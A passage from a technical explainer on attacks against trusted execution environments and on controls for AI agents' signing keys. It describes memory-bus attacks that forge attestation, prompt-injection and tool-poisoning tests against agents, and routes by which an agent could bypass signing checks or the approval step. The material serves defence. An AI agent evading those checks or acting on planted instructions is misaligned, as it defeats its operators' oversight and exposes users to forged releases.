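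A relay attack exposes whatever the client sends over the connection, including customers' prompts and any key the client has not encrypted separately for the program.

The company can require patched firmware and turn off migration, but it will learn of some flaws only after an attacker has had time to use them. It can limit the damage by having the registry also require a signature from a key that the release manager keeps on a separate device. An attacker who broke into the TEE would have the program's key but couldn't publish without the manager's.

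## Attacks on trusted execution environments through the memory hardware

A server keeps most of its data in memory modules that plug into the motherboard. Everything a TEE stores there travels from the processor over wiring called the memory bus, and anyone who can open the machine can attach equipment to that wiring. The processor therefore encrypts the data before sending it. On current servers this encryption has two weaknesses. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, and the processor does not check whether the data it reads back is the latest version. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that exploit one or both weaknesses with equipment costing $1,000 or less.

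### Repeated values and old values

*TEE Anchor* explains that Intel's and AMD's server processors mix the physical address into the encryption. Identical data therefore produces different ciphertext at different addresses. The encryption is still deterministic, because the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes.

Suppose the licence in the licensing example allows 50 requests a day, and the serving program stores the number left today at address 3. To store a number, the processor multiplies its secret key, 37, by the address, adds the number and keeps the last two digits. For 50 at address 3, 111 + 50 = 161, so the memory holds 61. At address 4, the same 50 would be stored as 98.

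| Time | Requests left | What the memory holds |
|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | 50 | 61 |
| Monday noon | 20 | 31 |
| Tuesday morning | 50 | 61 |

An operator who watches the bus sees 61 on both mornings and knows that the two values are equal. Because the count starts at 50 under the licence, the operator can also infer that 61 at this address means 50. With more such pairs, the operator can build a dictionary that translates encrypted values without the key. In the toy cipher, one pair is enough to decrypt every other number at that address. Real processors use the standard cipher AES, with which a pair only lets the operator recognise the same value when it recurs at that address. A dictionary is therefore useful mainly for data with few possible values, such as small counts or the entries of a known table.

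The missing freshness check allows a different attack. At noon on Monday, the operator replaces the 31 in memory with the 61 that was stored there that morning. The processor decrypts the 61 to 50, and the company gets 30 extra requests.

Adding a check value to memory does not stop the operator from restoring old data. *TME-Box* (2024) describes an optional mode of Intel's TDX, called cryptographic integrity, that stores a message authentication code (MAC), a check value computed with a secret key, for every 64 bytes of memory. If the operator makes up a value, its MAC will almost certainly be wrong. But an old value was genuine when it was stored, so the check passes if the operator restores both the value and its old MAC.

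### Why servers do without version numbers

Intel's earlier SGX for PCs avoided both weaknesses by giving each 64-byte block a version number that changes with every write. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) summarises the encryption as

ciphertext = plaintext ⊕ AES(address ‖ version)

where ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. In the toy cipher, the processor could multiply the key by the sum of the address and the version. The first write of 50 at address 3 then gives 98, and a third write of 50 gives 72, so an observer no longer sees a repeat. If the operator puts the 98 back after the third write, it decrypts to 76. The MAC covers the version too, so it no longer matches and the processor rejects the value.

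The version numbers also need protection, or the operator could restore an old version number along with the old data. At 8 bytes for every 64 bytes of data, 512 gigabytes of memory needs 64 gigabytes of version numbers, far more than fits on a processor. PC versions of SGX kept the version numbers in ordinary memory and protected them with a tree of further counters. Each level of the tree protected the one below, and only the top level was on the chip. If every node covers eight below it, 128 megabytes of memory needs seven levels and 512 gigabytes needs eleven. Reading one block of data can also require reading several levels of the tree.

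*Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025), first published in 2021, explains why Intel gave this up. Storing more counters on the chip increases the protected memory only in proportion to the storage. Adding levels to the tree uses more memory bandwidth, which was already slowing down programs that relied heavily on SGX. Without the tree, encryption adds only a small delay to each memory access. This allowed server chips to protect much more memory, up to 512 gigabytes according to the survey *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025).

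### From listening to the bus to dropping writes

All four attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment | Access needed | Products broken | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Direct access to the hardware | Intel SGX | The attacker extracts a key that signs attestation reports |
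| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under $50 | Limited access to the motherboard | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | The attacker reads and changes SGX memory and fakes SEV-SNP attestation |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Access to the hardware and control of the operating system | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | The attacker extracts Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
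| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | Under $200 | One brief visit and control of the system software | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | The attacker reads protected memory and forges attestation on TDX |

Lee, Jung and colleagues had already tapped the memory bus in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. They recorded which addresses an enclave used, since the bus carries those unencrypted. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Companies that relied on TEEs often argued that only a well-funded laboratory could carry out such an attack.

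WireTap is a passive attack, which means it reads memory traffic without changing it. Intel describes it as building a dictionary of encrypted values, like the operator's list of pairs in the toy example. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the researchers obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes and used it to forge reports that Intel's own verification software accepted. They demonstrated the attack on four blockchain networks that rely on SGX. On the test network of one, Secret Network, a forged report let them join and receive the secret seed from which the network derives its keys.

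Battering RAM is an active attack. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts and checks its memory, then makes two addresses lead to the same memory cell (Keysight, 2025). The attacker can use the second address to copy encrypted data and put it back later. KU Leuven, whose researchers took part, says the work builds on their 2024 attack BadRAM, which Intel and AMD had fixed in software. Those fixes did not stop Battering RAM because its interposer changes the addressing only after the checks are over.

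TEE.fail brought listening to DDR5. Chuang and colleagues built their interposer with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand electronics. They went after the key with which an Intel processor certifies its attestation keys. Intel's enclave uses this key to make ECDSA signatures. Each of these consists of two numbers, r and s, related by

s = (h + r·d) / k

Here h is the hash of the signed message, d is the private key and k is a secret number that the signer uses once. The arithmetic works with remainders, as in the RSA examples. Anyone can see h, r and s. Someone who also learns k can calculate the private key as d = (s·k − h) / r.

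Repeats in the encrypted data reveal k. To calculate r, the program fills a table with values and then looks up the entries that correspond to successive pieces of k. An eavesdropper who has recorded the encrypted table can match each lookup to its entry and recover k piece by piece. The attack needed only one signature, and it worked on a fully patched server that Intel's attestation service rated "UpToDate".

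The attack also worked on AMD's Zen 5 processors, which have a feature called ciphertext hiding. This feature stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory, but it does not stop someone from reading the same data on the memory bus. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, even though its code is written so that its running time does not depend on the key. If a company kept its publishing key in such a virtual machine, an attacker could steal the key even if the signing program had no flaws.

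*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits the lack of a freshness check, meaning the processor doesn't verify that the data it reads is the latest version. DDR5 had made Battering RAM's address trick impractical, so the attack uses an interposer that makes the memory module discard chosen writes without the processor detecting it. The module keeps the old data, which still decrypts correctly. The interposer's parts cost $159, excluding development and assembly. It runs at DDR5's full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 equipment had to slow the bus down, which made it easier to detect.

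On TDX, the researchers used dropped writes to corrupt a page table, which maps a virtual machine's addresses to physical memory locations. When Intel's trusted software sets up a new table, it fills it with empty entries. If the attacker drops those writes, the table keeps whatever data the attacker had already placed in that memory, and the attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any location in memory. What the attacker can do next depends on TDX's integrity mode.

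In the default mode, called logical integrity, the processor does not store a MAC, so the attacker can tamper with the settings of someone else's virtual machine. As with Fabricked, this only scrambles the encrypted debug setting, so each attempt has a 50 percent chance of turning on debug mode. Once the hypervisor has copied the memory, it can restore the original settings. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers demonstrated reading a victim's memory and switching to debug mode only under logical integrity.

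Cryptographic integrity blocks tampering between virtual machines with different keys, but the attacker can still forge attestation. The attacker starts a virtual machine with altered software and replaces the software's measurement with an approved program's. The measurement is encrypted under that machine's own key, so the new value is stored correctly, and the processor signs a genuine report containing it. The attack works in both modes. A key server that required cryptographic integrity would still send the model's key to the altered program.

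The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

### How one stolen key affects other machines

A key server normally accepts a report from any genuine, up-to-date chip, because a cloud provider may start the program on any of thousands of servers. An attacker can therefore buy one server, extract its key at home and use it to sign reports for software running anywhere. Goodin's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* points out that even a machine with another manufacturer's processor could then pass as an Intel TEE.

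A stolen key does not expose the memory of other people's servers, but the owners can no longer prove that their memory is protected, because a key server that accepts any chip cannot distinguish their attestation reports from forged ones. Intel can revoke the stolen key, but only after someone discovers the theft and identifies the chip the key came from.

An attack does more damage when many machines share a secret. Every validator (a computer that checks transactions) on Secret Network holds the same master key in an enclave. Chuang and colleagues extracted one node's key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without a forged report.

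TEE.fail also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, although the researchers did not extract a key from a GPU. A key server checks reports from both the CPU and the GPU, but the GPU's report was not tied to a particular virtual machine. The researchers forged the CPU's report with an Intel key they had extracted and used a GPU report from a different computer. They then ran a service for data-analysis notebooks and the front end of a language model outside any TEE, and both passed the checks. An attacker who obtains a model's key this way does not need to tap the GPU's memory.

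### The vendors' position and the researchers' reply

Intel and AMD both say that their products do not promise to prevent these attacks. Intel did not plan to issue a CVE, the public catalogue number for a security flaw, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It said, as it had in a 2021 publication, that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no integrity or replay protection against someone with physical access. Intel announced no change in this position in its *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. SC Media reports that both companies responded the same way to DDRop.

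AMD sometimes releases fixes for physical attacks. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack on its security processor that also needed physical access. The attack fell outside the threat model, but AMD released updates in December 2025. Firmware can be updated, but Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change its memory encryption, according to Chuang and colleagues.

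The researchers accept that the vendors' documents exclude these attacks, but Chuang and colleagues object that customers often buy TEEs so that they do not have to trust the operator. They give the example of BuilderNet, which helps assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and processes millions of dollars a month. The researchers showed that a dishonest server operator there could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that physical access to a cloud server is plausible. A technician could install an interposer during a single visit, someone could tamper with a server during delivery, or the police could compel access.

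*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) notes that the vendors assume the server is somewhere safe, which an attestation report cannot show. This assumption is reasonable for a customer who knows the building and trusts its staff. It is much less reassuring to a developer whose model runs on the server of the company the developer is trying to limit.

### Fresh memory, guarded buildings and known chips

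The most complete remedy is to bring back version numbers, or something equivalent, in new processors. Secure Scattered Memory, a research design that divides data into shares, protected against replay but reduced performance by about 10 percent compared with AES-XTS, the encryption mode that Intel's and AMD's servers use. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes protecting the connection between the processor and the memory module, which would avoid the overhead of a large tree. A new design has to address repeated ciphertext as well as the replay of old data. A design that only detected dropped writes would stop DDRop, but a listener could still build a dictionary. Neither proposal helps existing servers, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for the hardware to change as unrealistic.

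Intel recommends cryptographic integrity, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as additional protection against Battering RAM. It is still worth enabling despite DDRop because it protects one customer's virtual machine from tampering by another customer. It doesn't help a key server that relies on the measurement in an attestation report, and it doesn't stop TEE.fail.

Until the hardware changes, customers have to rely on guards and locked server rooms. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a large cloud provider would lose more in reputation and future business by attacking its own servers than it could gain. This is plausible for the company but less so for a bribed technician, and a court order could compel the company to attack anyway.

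A guarded building helps a remote key server only if the server can verify that a report came from that building. There are two main ways to add the missing evidence of location.

*TEE Anchor* relies on the unique identifier in each processor. The organisation that runs a data centre signs a certificate for every chip it owns. The key server compares the identifier in that certificate with the one in the attestation report and rejects any chip the organisation has not certified. An attacker can't pass this check with a key stolen from a server the organisation doesn't own, because Intel's certificate ties the key to that server's identifier. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel's TDX and SGX. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work similarly but only for Intel's TEEs, and AMD offers cloud providers a signing key that identifies them.

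*Proof of Cloud* ties the TEE's report to a signed statement from the same machine's TPM, which the cloud provider certifies. Rezabek and colleagues built the design on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX. According to *TEE Anchor*, the TPM's statement takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, and the design adds the risk of attacks on TPMs.

Both methods show that an organisation has vouched for a machine, but neither measures where the machine is, so a stolen server would still pass until the organisation revoked its certificate. A supplier could also extract a chip's key before delivering the server. Once the data centre had listed the chip, the supplier could sign reports from anywhere under the chip's trusted identifier. *TEE Anchor* leaves the organisation to deal with such attacks, and the organisation can reset some of Intel's platform information when it installs a server.

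### Who can reach the memory bus

A release agent can run commands, but it cannot plug an interposer board into a memory slot, whether a planted bug report has misled it or it is looking for a way around the approval step on its own. On a server with no interposer, it would need a software attack such as Fabricked. But once somebody has installed an interposer, DDRop runs entirely in software, so an agent that had taken over the hypervisor could carry out the attack.

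On some PCs, software alone can tamper with the memory hardware. Help Net Security's *Windows 11's strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026) describes an attack called Download More RAM. Memory modules carry a chip that reports their size to the computer, and several consumer brands leave this chip writable. A program with privileged access can make it report more memory than the module has, so that the extra addresses lead to memory already in use. Researchers at Birmingham and Durham used this to read data from enclaves that Windows 11 is supposed to protect even from administrators. They estimate that the affected product lines make up more than half of the high-performance consumer memory market. If the company gives its release agent administrator rights on a developer's desktop, it should therefore not rely on Windows to keep a signing key there out of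 the agent's reach.

A server's operator is in a much stronger position. If the developer's model runs on the company's own machine, an administrator who wants to remove the request limit can open the case, install an interposer and take as long as necessary. The administrator can then use a forged report to get the model's key for an altered program, which can save the decrypted weights. The developer can later revoke the chip's certificate and patch the serving program, but the company can still run the saved weights without any limit. Licences for AI chips have the same problem, since they restrain the chip's owner.

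The developer can reduce this risk by releasing the key only to chips in a data centre that it trusts and that the company does not control. If the company insists on using its own building, its certificate for the chip gives little assurance, because the company is the party the developer is trying to limit. The developer would have to send its own inspectors or guards, or accept that the limit will hold only as long as nobody at the company opens the server.

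## Keys that an AI agent can use but cannot read

A program in a TEE keeps its key in the server's memory while using it, so attacks on the memory hardware can recover the key. A hardware keystore is a device, such as a hardware security module (HSM), a TPM or a smart card, that holds a private key, signs what it receives and returns only the signature.

The release agent may need a signing key even though it is not allowed to publish. The company might want it to sign every commit, so that colleagues can tell its changes from an impersonator's. The agent then uses a key all day, and the company has to decide where to keep that key.

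### Four places to keep the key

*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes three ways of keeping an agent's key in software and proposes using hardware instead.

| Place | When the key is in the computer's memory | Who can copy it |
|---|---|---|
| File or environment variable | Whenever a program loads it; a key file is also readable on disk at any time | Any tool that runs with the agent's access rights |
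| Software vault that hands out keys | From each request until the program discards the key | Anyone who can read that program's memory |
| Isolated container | While the container holds the key, which never reaches the disk | Anyone with enough privileges to read the container's memory |
| Hardware keystore | Never, if the device created the key | Nobody, unless they break into the device |

A vault can sign data without handing out the key. HashiCorp's *Transit secrets engine* describes a part of its Vault software that does this on request, keeping the key in the vault's own memory, usually on another machine. The vault is still software, and HashiCorp's *Security model* does not promise protection against someone who can read the memory of a running vault. For the release agent, which has no access to the vault's machine, a signing vault hides the key about as well as hardware does. Hardware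 protects the key better against an intruder who has taken over the vault's server.

### How a keystore creates a key and signs

Most keystores accept a standard set of commands called PKCS #11, which the standards body OASIS maintains. A program first opens a connection to the device, called a session, and logs in with a PIN. It then sends a command to generate a key pair. The device keeps the private key and returns a handle, a number that refers to the key but contains no part of it. To get a signature, the program sends the handle and the data to be signed.

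Suppose the device holds the toy private key 7 (the public key is 3 and 33) and gives the program a handle, 5, that refers to it. To get "ship" signed, the program sends the device the handle and the word's hash, 19. The device returns the signature, 13. The program never receives the private key, and the handle doesn't work outside its session.

OASIS's *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Usage Guide Version 3.2* (2025) describes two labels that protect a key. A "sensitive" key cannot leave the device in readable form, and an "unextractable" key cannot leave it even in encrypted form. The company should set both, because otherwise a program could export the key encrypted under a second key whose value it has, then decrypt it. Nobody can remove either label later. The labels can't protect copies made before the key reached the device, so generating the key on the device is safest. The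 guide allows the "device" to be a program with no special hardware, so PKCS #11 support alone doesn't show that a key is in hardware.

### The confused deputy

An agent that cannot steal the key from a keystore can still request a signature on the wrong message. If planted text causes it to request a signature on "skip", whose toy hash is 22, the device raises 22 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, which is also 22. This is a genuine signature, so any verifier will accept it.

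This is a confused deputy problem. Hardy named it in *The Confused Deputy*, after an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, had permission to write usage statistics in a system directory. Users could choose a file for its debugging output. One user chose the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote it, although the user didn't have permission to change it.

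*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the problem by four conditions: a user lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. An outsider who files a bug report cannot sign the company's commits, but the release agent can. If the report leads the agent to get the outsider's code signed, all four conditions hold, even though the keystore worked as designed.

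The incident convinced Hardy that operating systems needed capabilities, tokens that both identify an object and grant the right to use it. Under such a system, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the user had none for the billing file. Capabilities help less with an agent that legitimately holds the right to sign. *Proof-of-Continuity* points out that possessing a token doesn't by itself tie its use to the authority behind a particular request.

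*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says that agents make the problem harder because they are exposed to prompt injection, and because their responses depend on the prompt and can vary between runs. Sambrook's poster about the same project, *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing*, adds that traditional keystores were built for programs that behave predictably.

The keystore itself offers little defence. PKCS #11, an OASIS standard, does not restrict which of the device's operations a user may perform after logging in. The standard has a setting that requires the PIN for every signature, but this does not help if the agent knows the PIN. If a person enters it instead, entering the PIN does not show them what they are signing.

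### Five layers in front of the keystore

Sambrook and Sovio, who did the work at Huawei's hardware security laboratory in Helsinki, put a checking program between the agent and the keystore. The operator, meaning the person or trusted program that starts the agent, sets the rules. A signing request depends on five layers:

1. The operator registers the agent and the keystore in advance, with a list of the tools the agent may use. An unregistered agent cannot open a session.
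2. Each session has an expiry time, a maximum number of signatures and an exact copy of the user's request. The system stores this copy before the agent reads any outside material, and the agent cannot change it.
3. Fixed rules check the tool and the number of signatures used. If the operator has registered the hash of an approved document, the program refuses to sign anything with a different hash. It also marks the session as tainted if the agent fetches a web page.
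4. A second AI model, the judge, compares the user's request with the proposed action and can block it. The judge receives details such as the file's name and size, but not its contents or the agent's explanation. The program then asks a person to decide if the judge is unsure, the session is tainted or the operator has not registered a hash. If nobody answers in time, it refuses.
5. The keystore signs and returns the signature.

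Before the agent reads anything, the operator uses a command that the agent cannot call to register the approved document's hash. Text that the agent reads later therefore can't change which document is approved. A new hash replaces the previous one, so the agent can't use an old approval to sign an earlier document.

Sambrook and Sovio found that attackers could mislead the judge into approving the wrong document. Their guarantee does not depend on the judge, because its approval must be accompanied by a matching hash or a person's consent. The judge is meant to reject obvious attacks before they interrupt anyone.

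### A patch approved beforehand

Suppose a developer has reviewed a specific patch, a set of changes to the code, and wants the agent only to apply and commit it. The developer computes and registers the hash of the resulting commit. In the toy version, the approved commit is "ship" and its hash is 19. If a planted instruction leads the agent to commit "skip" instead, the program computes 22 and refuses to pass the request to the keystore. If the agent commits "ship", the hashes match and the keystore can sign without further approval.

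The prototype hashes the state of the project's files together with the commit message. The developer therefore has to decide the exact message in advance, and the hash no longer matches if a colleague changes another file in the meantime. The hash also leaves out the time and the reference to the previous commit, which a normal git commit includes, so git cannot check the prototype's signatures without further work.

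A developer who already has the exact patch could sign it directly. Registering its hash instead saves the developer from waiting when the agent still has work to do before committing, such as running a long series of tests. Somebody still has to review the patch, but does so earlier.

### A patch the agent writes

If the developer asks the agent to find and fix a bug, the patch does not exist when the session starts, so there is no hash to register. The agent writes the fix and asks for a signature. The program checks the session and the fixed rules, the judge can block the request, and then a person has to decide whether to approve it.

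If text in a bug report has led the agent to hide a backdoor in the fix, the program can't detect it because there is no approved hash to compare the fix with. The judge can't find the backdoor either, since it does not receive the code. A person can find it, but only by reading the patch carefully.

Release packages usually have the same problem, since nobody knows a package's hash until it is built. If the build is reproducible, the release manager could build the package from reviewed source code on a separate machine and register its hash. The agent could then get a signature only for an identical package.

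### What the attack tests measured

Sambrook and Sovio tested the design with attack text from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. The planted text gave the agent one of four goals. Three were to get an unauthorized document signed, and the fourth was to read out the private key. They combined these goals with three ordinary tasks and ran each combination four times on three models, for 144 trials. They told the models to follow all instructions, so that the models' own caution would not hide the effect of the design.

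Without the protections, 26 of the 144 attacks succeeded, or 18.1 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 12.6 to 25.1). With all five layers and a registered hash, none succeeded (0 to 2.6 percent).

The 18.1 percent figure combines two comparisons. In the signing attacks, the unprotected agent used a keystore interface without the checks, and 18 of 108 attacks succeeded. This shows that hiding the key does not solve the confused deputy problem. In the theft attacks, the unprotected agent had the key in an ordinary file, and 8 of 36 attacks succeeded. The protected agent had no key file to read.

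The fall to zero is expected, because an unauthorized document has a different hash, so the program must reject it whatever the model does. The trials therefore mainly confirm that the program works. They don't show how well the design handles patches that the agent writes, because the operator had registered a hash in every protected trial. The attacks targeted documents, and the researchers report no separate success rate for commits. The trials used SoftHSMv2, a software emulator of a keystore, although the design also passed its functional tests on a real TPM. The emulator matters little for the signing result, because the hash check happens before the request reaches the device.

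With the protections in place, the models completed all 20 of the ordinary signing tasks they attempted, though the test program automatically approved any request that would have gone to a person. The researchers also made 80 direct attacks on the session system, such as replaying an old connection request or trying to exceed the signature limit, and all of them failed.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

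An attacker can also plant instructions in a tool's description, which an agent reads to learn what the tool does. This is called tool poisoning, and a malicious MCP server can do it even if every document the agent reads is harmless.

The researchers first ran attacks from the public MCPTox collection against the same three models without protection. Between 36.7 and 48.3 percent of the 60 trials per model succeeded. When they rewrote the attacks to target signing tools, the success rate fell to between 3.1 and 9.4 percent. They then wrote three attacks specifically for the keystore. These succeeded in 9 of 9 trials on one model, 8 of 9 on another and none on the third.

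With a registered hash, none of the rewritten or specially written attacks succeeded. The hash check doesn't depend on where the malicious instruction came from.

The researchers also tested the two vulnerable models without a registered hash, with 30 trials each. Without the protections, the attacks succeeded in 86.7 percent of trials on one model and 100 percent on the other. With them, the rate fell to zero, but only because the program sent the requests for human approval and treated the lack of an answer as a refusal. The result shows that the design sent requests for approval when it should have, but not that a person would have refused them.

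### How long a signature takes

With a registered hash and no judge, a signature took about 10 milliseconds on the emulator and 350 milliseconds on the TPM. The judge added about a second, bringing the totals to 1.07 and 1.41 seconds. A developer would hardly notice this delay when making a commit.

Sharing one TPM among many agents is a bigger problem. When 20 agents used it at once, without the judge, the average request took 31 seconds, and 67 of 100 requests failed because the agents' five-minute sessions expired while they waited for the device. The emulator averaged 168 milliseconds under the same load. The judge handled fewer than one request a second, however many agents were waiting. Sambrook and Sovio therefore intend the design for infrequent, valuable signatures, such as those on commits and documents.

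### Ways past the checking program

The study excludes attackers who control the operating system's kernel, physical attacks on the keystore, and attacks that infer the key from the timing of its operations. An attacker who controls the kernel still can't read an unextractable key, but may be able to bypass the checking program and request signatures directly from the keystore.

A coding agent may not need to attack the kernel to get signatures without the checks. Sambrook and Sovio describe how to set up git to sign commits through OpenSSH, a standard login and signing tool that can access the keystore directly. They warn that if the agent can run shell commands on such a machine and the same key is available there, an ordinary git command will produce a signature without any of the checks. They recommend separate keys for people and agents, and keeping this OpenSSH setup off machines the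 agent can reach. Running the checking program and the keystore on a different machine from the agent would also make them harder to bypass.

### The cost of asking people often

When the operator has not registered a hash, the guarantee depends on someone reading each request. Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge that people who get too many requests may approve them without reading them, and their prototype does not limit the number of requests.

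Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6 percent of testers refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

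Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated check that blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. But if reviewers refused malicious signing requests at the same rate as the testers, they would approve about 86 percent of them.

The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual prompts. People seem to examine a whole plan more closely than a single command, although some of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach. The company could therefore let the agent finish a patch without signing anything, have a developer review the complete patch once, and register its hash in a new session in which the agent could commit only that patch.

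## Tying each signature to one approved action

Registering a hash in advance approves one exact file, so the file must be known before approval. A release manager may want to approve something less exact, such as publishing one package within the next hour. The agent must not be able to widen that permission or reuse it.

### Permissions that can only shrink

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, introduced an access token whose holder can add restrictions but cannot remove them. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a check value. The check value comes from HMAC, a hash function that also takes a secret key:

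s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, caveat 1)
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, caveat 2)

K is a root key that only the issuing service knows. Each check value is the key used to compute the next one, and the macaroon contains only the last one.

Suppose the registry has given the release manager a macaroon that permits publishing any of the company's packages. At 14:00 the manager wants the agent to publish one of them within an hour. A toy version of HMAC adds the key and the message, squares the sum and takes the remainder after division by 97.

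| Message | Code | Calculation | Check value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 12 | (37 + 12)² = 2,401 | 73 |
| "Only the billing package" | 30 | (73 + 30)² = 10,609 | 36 |
| "Before 15:00" | 15 | (36 + 15)² = 2,601 | **79** |

The root key is 37, and the manager's own macaroon has the check value 73. The manager adds the two caveats without contacting the registry, which changes the check value to 79, and gives the agent the identifier, the caveats and the new check value. When the agent publishes, the registry starts from 37, repeats the calculations and gets 79. It then checks that the package and the time satisfy the caveats.

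If the agent changes the deadline to 18:00, with code 18, the registry computes 6 and refuses. To remove the deadline, the agent would need the earlier value, 36, which the manager did not pass on. In the toy version, the agent could try all 97 values and narrow the earlier value to 36 or 31. Real check values have 128 bits or more, which makes such a search infeasible.

A caveat can also require proof from another party. For example, the manager might require the company's testing service to confirm that the package passed its tests. The caveat contains two encrypted copies of a new key, one for the testing service and one for the registry. The testing service confirms the result by using the key to make a second macaroon, which the registry checks with its own copy of the key. The registry needs no prior relationship with the testing service.

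Macaroons are bearer tokens, so a thief who copies the agent's macaroon can publish the billing package until 15:00. The registry also has to hold a secret root key, which it wouldn't need if it checked digital signatures instead. Anyone who steals that key can create any permission.

*AIP* (2026), a proposal for identifying AI agents, considers macaroons suitable when all the verifiers belong to one trusted organisation. It reports that Google DeepMind has proposed tokens based on them for passing work between agents. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, use digital signatures instead, so other parties can verify a token without being able to create one. Their example policy for a bank issues a payment token that lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. If an agent passes a token to a helper, the action and the resource stay the same, and

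b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

where b is the number of calls allowed, e the expiry time and d the number of further handovers. The primed values belong to the helper. No person approves each payment, because the policy issues the tokens automatically. If the policy is too generous, the system will enforce it exactly as written.

### A mandate signed by a person

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator puts a person's signature at the start of the chain. The authenticator is a program that runs separately from the agent and holds the agent's keys in secure hardware. The person approves with a passkey, a key pair for logging in that its owner unlocks with a gesture such as a fingerprint. The design uses four kinds of key:

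| Key | Holder | Use | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver key | The person's passkey device | Signs mandates and approvals | Long-lived |
| Authenticator identity key | The authenticator's secure hardware | Identifies the authenticator | Life of the device or cloud environment |
| Agent credential key | The same hardware, with one key per agent and service | Signs the agent's requests to that service | Until the mandate expires or someone revokes the key; one task in the cloud |
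| Evidence key | The same hardware | Signs a record of each action | Replaced regularly |

The mandate is a signed statement that limits what the agent's key may authorize. It lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, the expiry date, and whether the agent may pass part of its authority to another agent. It also sets a minimum assurance level, which describes how well the hardware protects the key. At AL0, software holds the key. At AL1, the operating system's key store holds it without hardware isolation. AL2 requires dedicated hardware such as a TPM, and AL3 requires a TEE that also isolates the agent's code. A company could write a rule such as "publishing requires AL2 and human approval" without naming particular chips.

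The model cannot choose which website a signature is for, because the agent's runtime, the ordinary program that launches the agent and manages its connections, reads the address from the live connection. If a planted bug report sends the agent to a fake registry, the authenticator has no key for that address. A signature the fake registry obtained some other way would name the wrong site, so the real registry would reject it.

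### A publishing request from start to finish

Suppose the mandate lets the release agent save code changes freely but requires fresh approval to publish. The agent is preparing to publish version 2.4.0 of the billing package.

1. The runtime connects to the registry and records its address. The registry sends a new nonce, called the challenge.
2. The authenticator checks that the mandate has not expired, that it permits this action at this registry, and that the hardware still meets the required assurance level. It finds that publishing needs fresh approval.
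3. The authenticator assembles a record called AgentData. This contains the address, the challenge, the identifier of the agent's key, the mandate's hash, the assurance level, a counter and the requested action. It sends a summary of the action to the manager's phone.
4. The manager approves, and the passkey signs the hash of the AgentData.
5. The authenticator signs the AgentData with the agent's key and attaches the manager's approval.
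6. The registry checks that it knows the agent's key and has not revoked it, that the address is its own, that nobody has used the challenge before, and that the signature is valid. The counter must also have risen. If the last request was number 41 and this one is 41 again, someone may have cloned the key, so the registry revokes it.
7. The registry compares the mandate's hash with the one it has on file and checks the expiry date, the action, the assurance level and the manager's approval.
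8. If everything passes, the registry issues a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's key, and the agent uploads the package.

The agent cannot reuse the approval of version 2.4.0 to upload version 2.4.1, because the AgentData would have a different hash. But it might still upload a different file as version 2.4.0. To prevent this, the action in the AgentData has to include the package's hash, and the registry has to compare that hash with the hash of the file it receives in step 8.

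Ganesan has not built a full implementation, so there are no measurements of speed or usability, and the security analysis is informal. Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked the Shai-Hulud worm, since every publication would have needed a person's approval and the keys would not have worked on other machines. This is plausible but untested. Most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program requested a signature, so the authenticator has to identify the agent's processes in software, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat that check. Registries would also have to adopt the new checks or rely on an intermediary that does.

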